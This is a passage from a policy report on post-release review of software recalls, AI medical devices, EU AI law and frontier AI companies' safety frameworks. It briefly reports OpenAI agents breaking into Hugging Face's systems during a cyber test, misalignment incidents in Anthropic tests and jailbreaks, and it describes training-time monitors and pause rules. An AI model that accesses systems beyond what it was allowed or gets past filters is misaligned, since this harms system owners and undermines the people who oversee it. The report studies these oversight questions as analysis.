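The update spread quickly. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had updated 1,821,966 of the recalled cars (90%) by May 2024 and 98.8% by January 2026. Recalls that require a garage visit often leave a quarter or more of the vehicles unrepaired.

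But those figures only count installations. On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation because of the recall and opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) bases the inquiry on crashes in cars that already had the update and on the agency's own preliminary tests. In nine of the 20 crashes, the car hit something in its path. Six involved a loss of control on a slippery road, and in the other five the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on.

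In the tests, engineers covered the camera that watches the driver and found that the update made no detectable difference to when the warnings began. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars that received the update on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also already changed how sensitive the monitoring was after activation. A mechanic's repair normally stays in place, but a later software update can weaken or remove an earlier software fix, so the regulator has to keep checking that the fix is still there.

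Twenty crashes don't show that the update failed, because there might have been far more without it. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla to report by 1 July 2024 how many miles cars with and without the update drove each week, with Autopilot on and off. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) records that Tesla got more time for some of the answers in August. RecallCheck still listed the inquiry as open in April 2026, nearly two years after it began, and NHTSA has apparently not published a conclusion since. By comparison, Tesla updated 90% of the cars in less than five months.

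NHTSA sometimes accepts a software fix without a recall. In April 2026 it closed an investigation of a Tesla feature that lets owners move their cars remotely. Tesla had sent six updates, and the incidents were too rare and minor to justify more work, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026) reports that the agency said closing the case did not rule out a defect and that it might act again.

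The month before, the agency had stepped up an investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles. Here too, NHTSA (2026) plans to examine a fix, an updated system that should detect when the cameras can't see well. It also plans to study six recent crashes that may be related.

### Waymo's repeat recalls

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, operates its own fleet. It doesn't have to persuade any owners to install an update, and it can record every trip. If software recalls work well anywhere, they should work well here. Its recalls since the start of 2025 include these:

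| Recall | Vehicles | Problem | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | Inquiry into the fix, November 2026 |
| June 2026 | almost 4,000 | Entering freeway construction zones | Similar recall in November 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | Final fix still in development |
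| November 2026 | 4,488 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | Update reportedly sent |

The school-bus count comes from Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). Waymo finished installing that update on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December, after the repair was complete. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update.

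The high share of incidents after the update is weak evidence that it failed, because the period after it was also much longer. Suppose the count began with the school year in mid-August 2025. It would then include about three months of school before the update and perhaps eight and a half after it. Even if the update had cut the rate of incidents by 60%, slightly more than half of them would have come afterwards, and a growing fleet would push the share higher. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is weak evidence too, since police can only ticket what they notice. The number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after the update, would settle the question.

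The freeway problem looks more clearly like a repeat failure. In June, ABC7 Los Angeles described cars entering closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Five months later the company recalled its whole fleet over closed freeway lanes, and again over police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Hale counts 11 entries into closed lanes (*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026). The June update may have worked for the exact situations it targeted but missed others that a human driver would consider the same.

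Waymo has no final fix ready and is keeping its cars off freeways. California had barred them from state freeways a few days before the November recalls. The state's motor vehicle department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The department cited three cars that had entered construction zones and one that tried to get past a highway patrol car slowing traffic. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries.

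California can do this because, unlike the federal government, it requires a permit for driverless cars. It restricted only the kind of road where the cars were failing, so passengers could still use them on city streets. A regulator could similarly switch off one of an AI model's tools, or one type of task, while the developer works on a repair.

### Proof that a fix worked

An update costs very little to send. To find out whether it worked, somebody has to carry out a second review, with its own tests and its own data, and the rarer the failure, the longer that review takes. Suppose failures used to arrive at a steady rate, and the fleet has now driven far enough since the update that the old software would have produced $k$ failures on average. If the true rate has fallen to a fraction $r$ of the old one, the chance of seeing no failures at all is

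$$e^{-rk}$$

If the update only halved the rate ($r = 0.5$), this chance falls to 5% when $k$ is about 6. So to be 95% confident that an update at least halved the failure rate, a company must see no failures over a period in which it would previously have expected about six. If its cars had been entering closed lanes twice a month, that period is three months. If they had done so once a year, it is six years, and the company would probably have replaced the software by then.

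Direct tests are quicker when somebody knows what to test. NHTSA didn't need crash statistics to find that the warnings started no earlier with the camera covered. In Heron's case, the research team could try its old jailbreak against a new filter in an afternoon. Finding out whether other jailbreaks still worked would take much longer.

Car makers could also compare the old and new software in randomly chosen vehicles, as AI developers can with their users. This would leave some people with the faulty version for longer, so it would be hard to justify when the defect is dangerous and the repair is promising. It seems reasonable when nobody is sure that the repair is an improvement.

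Ordinary car software has the same problem. Ford recalled Maverick pickups in September 2024 because the reversing camera image could freeze, and dealers installed new software. Five owners have complained that the image still froze after the repair, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix in October 2026.

### AI medical devices

Medical devices must pass a government review before sale in the United States, but the review can be light. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which often requires no clinical trial. The manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. After clearance, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, normally within 30 days. If they correct or remove a device to reduce a risk to health, they must tell the FDA within ten working days.

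In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, August 2025), Branden Lee and colleagues examined recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6%) accounted for 182 recalls, an average of three each, so a recalled device was often recalled again. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

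If recalls came at a constant rate, that last figure would imply a median time to recall of about 1.2 years, much shorter than the 4.2 years in Downing's study of drugs. Even then, only about 13% of the recalls would have come within a 90-day challenge window. The true median is probably longer, since many of the devices were too new in 2024 to have had a late recall.

Lee and colleagues found that recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation, which suggests that a better first review would have prevented some of them. They also found that publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but had more than 90% of the recalls. Pressure from investors to launch early might explain this, but larger companies may also have more customers to notice faults. The FDA's list of AI devices includes whole scanners that contain some AI, so some of the recalls may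 have been unrelated to the AI.

### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which gives it a reason to leave a mediocre algorithm unchanged. In December 2022, Congress addressed this problem by letting the FDA approve a range of future updates when it first reviews a device, through a predetermined change control plan.

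FDA guidance from December 2024 says that a plan for AI software should have three parts. One describes the intended changes. Another sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and send out the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, as long as the new version finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a separate set of test scans. If a version passes, the company can release it without asking again. If it fails, the company keeps the old version. To make the software look for tumours as well, the company would need a new submission. (The EU's AI Act similarly exempts changes planned at the first assessment from its rules on substantial modification.)

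Under these plans, some of the second review happens before the update. Nearly five months after the Autopilot recall, NHTSA was asking Tesla whether it had estimated how many crashes the changes would prevent. A company with a change plan, by contrast, has to choose its tests and pass marks before it knows the results, so it can't pick a flattering measure afterwards. The test may still differ from real use, and if the company repeatedly retrains against the same test cases, each pass will be weaker evidence that the update works.

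Heron's developer could use such a plan to strengthen its filter within days of learning about a jailbreak. The plan might require each new filter to block a stated share of known attacks without refusing too many harmless requests. But it would not help anyone detect the water-plant problem, which arose even though the developer had changed nothing.

### How long should the duty last?

A manufacturer can't repair every old product forever. EU law has recently set different time limits for repairing software and for paying compensation, and neither matches the American limit for cars.

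The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software or a network connection, but not cars or medical devices, which have their own rules. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to fix security weaknesses throughout a product's support period. That period must last at least five years, or as long as the manufacturer expects people to use the product, if that is shorter. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after release, or until the support period ends, if that is later.

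The Act's reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The report must describe the fix, but the manufacturer doesn't have to wait to see whether attackers find a way around it.

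The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Under the old rules, a company could often escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first sold the product. The new directive removes that defence if the defect came from an update under the company's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if a physical injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, but an ordinary update doesn't.

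| Duty | Normal limit |
|---|---|
| Free repair of a defective car (US) | 15 years from first sale |
| Fixing security weaknesses (EU) | At least five years, or the expected time of use if shorter |
| Keeping a security update available (EU) | At least ten years from its release |
| Compensation for a defective product (EU) | Ten years, or 25 for injuries slow to appear |

A five-year support period would outlast most frontier models. But a hospital that still depends on an old model can't have someone else repair it, as the owner of an old car can, because the model runs on the developer's servers. It would therefore make more sense to require developers to repair a model for as long as they give anyone access to it, rather than for a fixed period after the sale. Liability has to last longer, because people may discover an injury only after the developer has shut the model down.

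## What have AI companies promised to re-examine after release?

Frontier model developers have taken on continuing duties in voluntary safety policies, some of which predate any law on the subject. Most of these duties apply before a company releases its next model. The companies have promised much less about models already in use.

### If-then commitments

The early policies relied on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, the developer will either have stated safeguards in place or stop. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, the developer would need filters that are hard to get around and better protection against theft of the model before continuing. It makes sense to promise this early because once a model is ready to sell, staff can easily think of reasons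 why the commitment doesn't apply to it.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, building on a proposal by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The policy sorted the required protections into "AI Safety Levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment that the company won't train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it has measures that keep the risk acceptable.

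Such a promise works only if someone keeps checking whether a model has reached the stated capability. Anthropic originally planned new tests whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold, and every three months to account for improvements made after training. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling both would have triggered a test. The three-month rule mattered more for models already released, because prompting and tools improve even when a model's parameters stay the same.

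In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late. It said the delay had let its staff refine their elicitation, and it extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". That fits the suspicion that deadlines rush drug reviewers, but Anthropic had just missed its own deadline and had an obvious interest in making this argument. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and replaced both triggers with regular reports.

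### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. The policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations still have an if-then form, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

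Anthropic's main continuing duty is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. For each model, the company must describe the evidence about its capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must therefore reassess every public model at least twice a year, even if nothing has gone wrong.

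A report describes the situation as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Suppose a safeguard fails the day after that date. If the company publishes the report 30 days after the coverage date and the next one six months later, the public could wait seven months for an analysis of the failure.

Anthropic must publish an earlier analysis in two situations:

- when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public
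- within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those models, either from misalignment (behaviour at odds with what its developers intend) or from automated research

Both situations involve a new or newly assessed model that goes beyond the earlier ones. A jailbreak, an incident or a newly discovered ability in an old public model doesn't require an early update. If Anthropic had built Heron, its analysis of the researchers' discovery in month eight could wait for the next scheduled report. The discovery might not appear in that report either, because the policy focuses on chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate framework, which it wrote to comply with California law and other rules.

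The company would probably act sooner than the policy requires. Its 2024 plans included quickly retraining filters against newly found jailbreaks. But if it didn't act sooner, a customer or regulator couldn't point to a deadline in the policy.

Other parts of the policy are goals. Anthropic publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of planned improvements and grades its own progress. It describes these plans as "not hard commitments", but says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The company recorded this as complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

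### Who checks the reports?

An outside review is required only if a report covers "highly capable" models and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has helped double the pace of AI progress in a way that looks likely to accelerate further. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose members have no financial stake in the company, can also request a review.

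Anthropic has let METR review parts of its reports. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February 2026 report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version much as METR's updated review had anticipated. So an outsider with no power over the company can get a published analysis reopened if the company cooperates.

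METR also examined the August report, publishing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, almost 12 weeks after the report. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic treats as an early warning. If they had, a heavily redacted report would have required outside review. Anthropic's own judgment about whether its models have crossed the threshold therefore helps determine whether anyone else must check that judgment.

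### What the August 2026 report revisited

Anthropic published a *Risk Report* on 14 August 2026, about six months after its first one and 30 days after the new report's coverage date. The report retrospectively raised the company's February rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

The reason was a failed safeguard, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logs that would have revealed the problem. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Many of the firms that supplied these workers couldn't have screened out even the less skilled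 kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent through the platforms for signs of misuse. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring about that period, though how reassuring depends on how many dangerous conversations Claude missed. Anthropic also concluded that it was now more likely to have other problems of this kind that it didn't know about.

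The February report came out while the filters were still off. Its writers hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so a regular review of every public model missed a failure that had already lasted about nine months. The company fixed the problem in April and published its account in August. The policy allowed that delay because Anthropic can normally wait until the next Risk Report to report changes and lapses in its safeguards.

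Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but wanted to allow for more uncertainty. In a review that Anthropic printed in the report, Claude wrote that the change was "genuinely contested inside the company".

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises many of the report's arguments and thinks that even a "low" rating for misalignment risk may be too optimistic. But he changed his mind about the value of such reports because Anthropic disclosed embarrassing failures it could have kept quiet. In one case, filters that should have removed transcripts of misbehaving models from the training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models.

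The report changed two risk ratings, but neither The Next Web's account nor Mowshowitz's much longer one mentions Anthropic withdrawing or restricting a public model as a result. Anthropic repaired the filters before it changed the rating. So far, the reports have served mostly as a public record of what the company has already found and fixed, rather than as a way to reopen deployment decisions. They are still useful because outsiders can compare each report with the last.

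Anthropic activated part of its safety policy, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause applies to future releases and does not affect models already on sale.

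### OpenAI's six-month check

In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI promised to reassess its safeguards when new evidence appears. A significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers train it further, can also require a new review. The framework has two main thresholds. Models with "High" capability need adequate safeguards before release, and models with "Critical" capability need them during development too.

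OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, is more specific. Under the framework, OpenAI records the conditions under which its justification for deploying a model may fail. It must also do a new risk assessment of any model covered by the EU's AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. It then updates the Model Report, which sets out the assessment, "as appropriate". The framework's examples of such grounds are further training that changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses of the model within OpenAI's own systems and a serious incident.

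This would probably cover Heron. The examples don't include new tools made by third parties, but the general wording is broad enough to cover them. OpenAI also already treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do, and a company that accepts this would find it hard to argue that the old test result was still conclusive.

There is also a fixed check. Every six months OpenAI must decide whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models. It can decide against an update for any of these reasons:

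- The model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

The exemption for an upcoming release saves work on a model that will soon no longer be at the frontier. But customers may keep using the old model long after its successor is released, and a company that releases models often could use the exemption often. The exemption for unchanged capabilities might even cover Heron, depending on how OpenAI interprets "changed".

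OpenAI hasn't set a deadline for completing a new assessment after it receives bad news, and it hasn't promised to withdraw a model while it investigates.

### The August 2026 pause

OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided which workloads could safely restart, one at a time.

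On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a different model that was then unreleased. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development at that point to work out further safeguards. OpenAI announced a pause on 18 August, which Fortune describes as the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety.

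OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold. Many Astra workloads also stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, but those that already met the new standard continued.

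This only partly fits a strict if-then commitment. OpenAI made a real sacrifice by slowing down, but some work on Astra continued. The dates also suggest that the threshold wasn't the only cause. If the two-week pause had ended by 18 August, it must have begun before the company reached its conclusion about Astra on 7 August.

OpenAI also introduced a much faster review for its own research. Automated monitors examine what the most capable models do with tools during training and tests, and the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches.

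These rules apply to training, testing and internal use. OpenAI has not made a similar promise to pause a public product when staff can't resolve a warning in time. The company is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the current version may not be used again after the first serious use of its Critical threshold.

### Google DeepMind and the comparison

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, testers set a lower alert threshold for each level, so they should have warning before a model reaches it. If existing safeguards may not be enough, the company's response can include pausing deployment or further development.

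The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, until it retires the model or releases a more capable one. If monitoring after release shows a need, the company may update a model's safety case and safeguards, but it doesn't have to. As with OpenAI's exemption for upcoming releases, the company can shift its attention to its newest model while people are still using an older one.

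| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A significantly more capable public model, or a riskier internal one | Reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the risk has weakened | A more capable version, or monitoring that shows a need |
| Deadline | A report every three to six months; 30 days for a riskier internal model | A decision every six months on whether to update | No fixed interval |
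| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| Outside check | Compulsory for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models, or if the trust asks | Optional | Optional |
| Stated consequence | A published risk analysis | A new assessment and, where appropriate, a new Model Report | A possible change to the safety case or safeguards |

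None of the three companies has promised to restrict a public model within a set time if new evidence undermines the case for releasing it. Anthropic has the firmest timetable, and OpenAI's trigger best fits a discovery like Heron's. A policy that combined the two would be stronger than either company's current one.

The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The criteria include monitoring for new kinds of risk after release, and nearly all the companies lacked a systematic way to identify risks they didn't already know about.

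These scores measure what companies have written down, so a developer that monitors its models well but writes little about it would score badly. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's newer framework. But the weakness they revealed also appeared in Anthropic's February report, where the company carefully examined the risks on its list and missed the contractor platforms.

### Can a company rewrite its own duties?

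Anthropic changed two of its thresholds shortly before the August report. Its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, but since May 2026 it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, the company said in August that its models might give such groups significant help but didn't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it might have had to conclude that its models met the threshold.

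The other change took effect on 8 July, a week before the coverage date. Anthropic clarified that its automated-research threshold isn't crossed if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if it is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools.

Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks they should usually honour the threshold anyway, because people rushing towards a release are good at finding excuses. He also accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen a rule, since otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. Commercial pressure on them is growing, though. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, and that the day before,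 critics published a statement about its risk-taking that more than 1,000 people have now signed.

The companies can reply that they wrote the early rules before anyone knew what to measure. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help as a reason for stronger protections. A year later, the company decided that the level of ability it had chosen didn't justify them. It also dropped a rule that testers should spend 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities (elicitation), and a planned safety margin that its tests weren't precise enough to confirm. Keeping those rules would have wasted effort and perhaps given false reassurance.

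That reply is convincing about test methods, but competition was the main reason Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite dropped the promise to keep risk acceptable regardless of what other developers did. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to popularise if-then commitments and now works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both companies were open about these conditions, but customers and the public can rely much less on a promise that depends on what competitors do.

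Uncertainty about measurement is a good reason to let a company improve its tests, but it doesn't explain why a looser rule should apply to models the company has already built. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, but the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Anthropic could instead tighten rules immediately and apply looser ones only to models whose training hasn't begun. The August report would then have had to use the old thresholds for the July models.

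## What do AI laws require once a system is on the market?

A company can't change a law the way it can change its own safety policy. The European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws on what AI developers must do after release. The EU's AI Act requires developers to collect evidence about their systems and lets officials order changes to systems already in use. The state laws mostly require reports, and they don't let officials restrict a model because of what a report contains.

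### Who the AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Annex I lists product laws, such as those for medical devices, and AI used as a safety component of a product covered by these laws can also be high-risk. Heron is a general-purpose model, so it isn't high-risk in itself, but a hiring tool built on it would be.

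Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed them because the technical standards and many national authorities weren't ready.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
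| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

In practice, the duties to monitor systems and report incidents will probably start on the new dates, even though the regulation did not postpone the articles that contain them. Those articles cover only high-risk systems, and the article that defines such systems has no effect until then.

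### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan. The Commission was originally going to impose a standard template for the plan, but now only has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The Act doesn't fix how often a developer must analyse the data.

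*Article 73* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act sets more exact rules for incidents. A developer must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a likely link to its system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The developer must then investigate and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause, but it doesn't need their permission.

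The authority must also take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. These can include a recall if the risk is serious and nothing else would remove it. At most 22 days should therefore pass between a developer learning of an incident and the authority acting on it.

These deadlines apply only after serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement of fundamental rights, so a laboratory demonstration like the one with Heron isn't a serious incident under the Act. Real attacks on a water plant might not be reported under Article 73 either. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, the Commission wants companies in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, to use those rules for everything except violations of fundamental rights. That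 avoids duplicate paperwork, but reports about one AI system could go to several authorities.

### Certificates that expire

Under Article 44 of the EU AI Act, a certificate for a high-risk system lasts at most four years for the uses listed in Annex III and five years for products covered by Annex I. The certifier can renew it after a new assessment, and must suspend or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements and the developer doesn't fix the problem.

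However, most of the systems in Annex III will never have a certificate. Under Article 43, developers assess their own systems in seven of Annex III's eight areas, including hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside certifier. A hiring tool therefore has no certificate that would expire, and no outsider has to approve it before it goes on sale.

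### When does a change require a new assessment?

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies this definition to hypothetical cases. (CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, which supported the project.) In one case, a retailer buys a tool that ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to decide on promotions, gives it staff performance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification, so the retailer would take over the developer's legal duties.

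Smaller changes to the same tool are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses it for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the tool regularly on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly changes how well the tool works for different groups.
- It lowers the score that applicants need for the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one.

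A change to one system can also make another less safe. In CERRE's second case, a hospital has software that estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another company's software monitors patients afterwards and raises the alarm sooner for those with a high risk score. The first company retrains its software on more recent patients, as it had planned from the start, so the update doesn't count as substantial. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm software may respond too late even though it hasn't changed.

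For systems that keep learning in use, the EU AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the first assessment specified in advance. CERRE points out that developers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and a broad definition means fewer assessments later. The FDA's change plans for medical devices work similarly, but the FDA has to approve each plan, while the developer of a hiring tool in the EU will normally approve its own.

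### Systems already on the market

High-risk systems already on sale when the rules start are exempt under Article 111(2) unless their design changes significantly. The Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The exemption covers a type and model rather than individual copies, so a company that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies indefinitely. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply by a fixed date, 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

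For these systems, new evidence does not reopen the old decision. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI still apply, as do other laws, such as those against discrimination. But under the wording of Article 111(2), the rest of the Act does not apply to an exempt system, so its developer doesn't need a monitoring plan or have to report incidents under Article 73. If researchers found in 2029 that the tool rejected qualified women, that discovery would not end the exemption, though a redesign to correct the problem might.

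HumanXAI (2026) reports the criticism that companies have a reason to put systems on the market before December 2027. They also have a reason to leave those systems unchanged afterwards. Commercial pressure will probably limit this, since a hiring tool that never improves will lose customers. But the exemption makes the definition of a substantial modification more important. A narrow definition makes routine updates cheap, as CERRE wants, but it also lets companies update old systems more without losing the exemption.

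The EU has a different rule for general-purpose models. Those released before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027, even if they are not changed.

### Acting against a system that follows the rules

Article 82 gives national authorities the clearest power to reopen a decision. If an authority evaluates a high-risk system and finds that it complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, the authority must require the company to remove the danger. The Commission then decides whether the measure was justified.

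The authority doesn't need to show that anything has changed since the release. It could act because it now interprets an old file differently, which is the kind of reversal developers have most reason to fear. The Commission's review gives developers some protection, though it comes after the national measure.

The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, usually supervises systems made by the same company as the general-purpose model they are built on, which include many well-known chatbots. The Office can inspect the company, order a recall and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. If a national authority asks the Office to step in, it has up to four months to say whether it will.

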